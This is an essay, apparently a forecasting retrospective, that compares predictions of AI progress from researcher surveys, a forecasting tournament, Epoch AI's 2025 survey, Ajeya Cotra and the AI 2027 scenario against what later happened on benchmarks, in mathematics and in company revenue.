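The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in November 2025 that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's Putnam, on which the best student scored 90. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Work at that level came 40 years earlier than researchers had expected in 2016, and 11 years earlier than researchers had expected in 2022.

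When Alexander graded the 2016 answers, six milestones had come sooner than forecast and six later. However, he used only the answers to one wording of the question, which asked for the year in which the chance of reaching a milestone would be 50%. Researchers who were instead asked for the chance by a fixed year expected slower progress. Grace and colleagues averaged the two wordings, which moves the forecast for the history essay from 2023 to 2026, so by their figure AI wrote it three years early.

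Some of the milestones counted as late may also have been feasible on time. The researchers were estimating when a task would be feasible, meaning that a top laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to. AI may have failed to beat the best Angry Birds players only because no top laboratory tried very hard.

The 2022 answers did much worse. Nine milestones arrived early and none late, though none could have been late yet, because every forecast date was 2024 or later and Alexander was writing in 2023. The size of the errors is better evidence. If the researchers were well calibrated, about one milestone in ten, or about three of the 32, should arrive before the date by which they gave it a 10% chance. Eight already had. Some milestones had been reached before the survey began, including the poker one, for which researchers in 2022 forecast a date eight years after AI had reached it.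 ChatGPT met five more about three months after the survey closed, and the researchers had expected those to take between four and ten years.

The forecast date for human-level AI eventually moved too. Grace and colleagues define this as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is stricter than most definitions of AGI because it includes physical work. Researchers gave it an even chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2022 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 researchers a year later and found that the date had moved to 2047. The wait had shrunk from 45 years to 38 and then to 24. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for a general AI system moved even further, from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025).

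Fusion forecasts mostly moved the other way, with the expected date of a commercial plant slipping from 2012 to 2041 over twenty years. But a forecast can move closer without being right, and the AI researchers' dates are not very reliable. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, which should be nearly the same thing, the answer was 2116.

### The 2022 tournament and the expert panel

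AI researchers may have made these errors because they are experts in AI, not in forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* provides a test of this explanation. In 2022 the institute brought together 169 people, including 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The table shows the probabilities that the superforecasters and the AI experts gave to what later happened.

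| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters did worse than the experts on all four. Language models improving faster than expected would cause all four failures, so they aren't independent. Both groups were too optimistic about clean energy technology, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology in general. For the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the median forecast was $4.50 per kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. The actual cost was $7.50.

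Across the 38 questions the institute could score, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. This supports people who answer sceptics by extrapolating from past data, at least for questions a few years ahead.

The tournament also included longer-term forecasts. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that superforecasters gave a median date of 2060 for "advanced AI", which had to pass a two-hour Turing test and three other tests. The AI experts gave 2046, but there were only nine of them. The experts' short-term forecasts were better than the superforecasters', but the institute found almost no correlation between short-term accuracy and people's views on long-term risks, so that accuracy may not be much reason to prefer the experts' long-term dates.

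In June 2025 the institute began a panel that surveys experts repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that they spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, whereas Grace's first survey took about 12. More thought didn't cure the underestimates. The median expert expected the best AI to score 33% on a very hard programming test by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of its problems, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges. (The problems change over time, so later scores could be lower.)

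*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also reports that a quarter of the experts on the panel gave AI a chance of about 81% or more of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. One of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI assistance in November 2026.

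The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a survey, begun in April 2026, that asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median estimate was 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters, whereas in 2022 superforecasters had given later dates than experts.

### Forecasts for 2025

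People who already expected fast progress might have been expected to do better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores 421 of them, mostly people early in their careers. Half thought AI would outperform people at every task by 2030. They made these forecasts around the end of 2024:

| Measure | At the time | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 55% | 88% | 81% |
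| FrontierMath, extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

(Annualised revenue is one month's revenue times twelve.)

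Some of the forecasters' predictions about tests were too high and others too low, which is a clear improvement on 2022. Their worst economic forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey gave them an old revenue figure. But even if the more optimistic forecasters had tripled the true figure of about $6.4 billion instead of the old one, they would have predicted about $19 billion, which is still far too low.

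The heads of AI companies made the opposite mistake. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) lists three of their forecasts for 2025. Musk expected chatbots to become smarter than humans, OpenAI's Sam Altman expected fully autonomous AIs to join the workforce, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90% of all code. None of this had happened two weeks into 2026. AI was writing 90% of the code at Amodei's own company by September, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported in October, but his forecast covered all code.

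### Cotra and the authors of AI 2027 grade themselves

Ajeya Cotra came third among the 421. In a review of those forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she reports overestimating progress on every test except FrontierMath and expecting about $17 billion in revenue. She calls this the reverse of the usual view that people underestimate test scores and overestimate how useful AI is.

Her forecasts for 2026, published on 14 January, erred in the other direction. She forecast that METR's time horizon would be 24 hours, with only a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. By March she had raised her forecast to over 100 hours. She wrote on Planned Obsolescence (2026) that it was no longer very plausible that AI agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. In January she had also given a 10% chance that AI would take over nearly all AI research by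 December. Other forecasters told her this seemed high, but after the new results she thought it was about right.

She had also listed five tasks that AI probably wouldn't manage in 2026, expecting to be wrong about one. The list included writing a paper from scratch that a top mathematics journal could publish. The Erdős result in May probably counts, so AI took about four months to do this.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a group called the AI Futures Project, is more detailed. It describes AI taking over coding in early 2027 and becoming superintelligent by the end of that year. The group grades it by pace. If something takes ten months to reach the level it reaches after six and a half months in the scenario, its pace is 65%. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives about that figure for 2025 as a whole:

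- **Early:** OpenAI's annualised revenue, at about $20 billion against a forecast of $18 billion.
- **About on time:** METR's 80% time horizon, compared with the central path of the group's model. (It was well behind the curve that the group originally published, which contained an error.)
- **Late:** SWE-bench Verified, where the best score in mid-2025 was 74.5% against a forecast of 85%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion about four months late, and AI was speeding up AI research less than expected.

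At this pace, the 21 months between the scenario's publication in April 2025 and the beginning of 2027 become about 32 (21 ÷ 0.65), which moves the start of the takeover to the end of 2027. Events set at the end of 2027, 33 months after publication, move to 51 months after it, or mid-2029. The group expects a somewhat longer wait because growth in computing power should slow.

The group got 65% by averaging over categories, because almost half of the individual predictions were about computing power. Averaging over the predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%.

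In August, AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. The increase may not all be acceleration, because the group had removed some old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 test scores that had come late. The update also found new misses. In the scenario, China's government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened, and AI hasn't become nearly as prominent a political issue as the group predicted.

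### Do tests come early and profits late?

Patel has said that AI gets more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict. If so, both sides could cite the record as support. The 2022 tournament fits the first half of his claim, but the forecasts for 2025 don't fit the second half, since Cotra and the 421 forecasters as a group underestimated revenue more than anything else they forecast.

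Fast revenue growth in early 2026 led some people to forecast too much. In July, Wiblin thought OpenAI and Anthropic were on track for a combined annualised revenue of over $200 billion by December (*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, 2026). Growth then slowed. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion and had hardly changed in two months. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion comes to $68 billion a year, which makes the combined figure about $118 billion, and probably somewhat more by now. This sum is rough because the companies count sales through partners differently. Cotra's January forecast of $110 billion for the two companies and xAI was close. *AI 2027* had the leading company reaching $55 billion in 2026, and Anthropic has passed that.

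Adoption has been much slower. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December, and the share is rising gradually. In Gallup's third-quarter survey, 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies saw any effect on their operating profit, the same share as before. None of these figures has a forecast to compare it with, so they don't show that adoption is slower than predicted.

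The record may divide better by how easily a computer can check the work than by whether a forecast was about tests or the economy. Wiblin reports that METR and others find that the amount of feedback a task provides is the best single predictor of where AI improves fastest. This would explain why progress in mathematics came earlier than forecast. It would also explain why revenue did, since programming is easy to check and easy to sell. AI still struggles to run a business, where feedback is slow and unclear.

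Even forecasters who expected AI to do better on easily checked tasks underestimated the gap. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports an earlier expectation that AI's time horizon on easily checked software tasks would be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but it turned out to be around 20 times as long. Angry Birds is an exception to this pattern, even though a computer can score it instantly.

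### When did the errors change direction?

AI researchers' forecasts looked less accurate in the 2022 survey than in the 2016 one. Alexander suggests that researchers may have been choosing a number of years that sounded reasonable, such as six years for a task that seemed hard but not impossible, rather than getting worse at forecasting. Someone who always says "six years" will look accurate if the task takes seven, but will be five years off if asked again a year before it happens.

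The data partly support this. The median shift in researchers' predicted dates between the two surveys was three years. The dates should have moved six years later if researchers had kept giving the same number of years from the survey date, and not moved if they had been consistent and learned nothing new.

No single correction has worked since then. A forecaster who expected faster progress after 2022 would have overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores in 2025, and would have been too cautious in early 2026 after adjusting for that mistake. Karpathy said in October 2025 that AI agents would take another decade to work properly, but two months later he wrote that they were transforming his profession. Errors also varied by who was forecasting. Company heads predicted progress too early in the same year that independent forecasters underestimated revenue.

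The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts, each for the following year, and counts 33 (48%) as correct. That is close to the 45% hit rate of Kahn and Wiener's 1967 forecasts about technology in general. Without a probability for each forecast, we can't use either hit rate to judge whether to expect AI sooner or later than people say.

### Were the tests already nearly solved?

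Sceptics can reasonably reply to the early test results that scores on these tests were always likely to rise quickly. Researchers design tests that current models mostly fail but can just begin to pass, because a test on which every model scores zero can't distinguish between them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that tests meant to stay difficult for years now last only months. Researchers rarely write tests for abilities that are far beyond today's models and might take decades, so the results have the same selection problem as a list of technologies chosen by how they turned out.

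But it can't explain why forecasters were surprised. The people in the 2022 tournament knew the tests and could look up AI's current scores, and they still gave low probabilities to the scores AI later achieved. No one chose the hardest mathematical targets with AI in mind, either. The International Mathematical Olympiad began in 1959, Erdős made his conjecture in 1946, and the Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859. Grace's list of milestones also dates from before the outcomes, and it includes failures.

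The sceptics' reply is stronger when someone uses test scores to predict when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI found that forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as those who expected it later. Someone could predict every score correctly and still expect a long wait for AGI. Erdil expects a long wait because he thinks the tests leave out most of what AGI requires.
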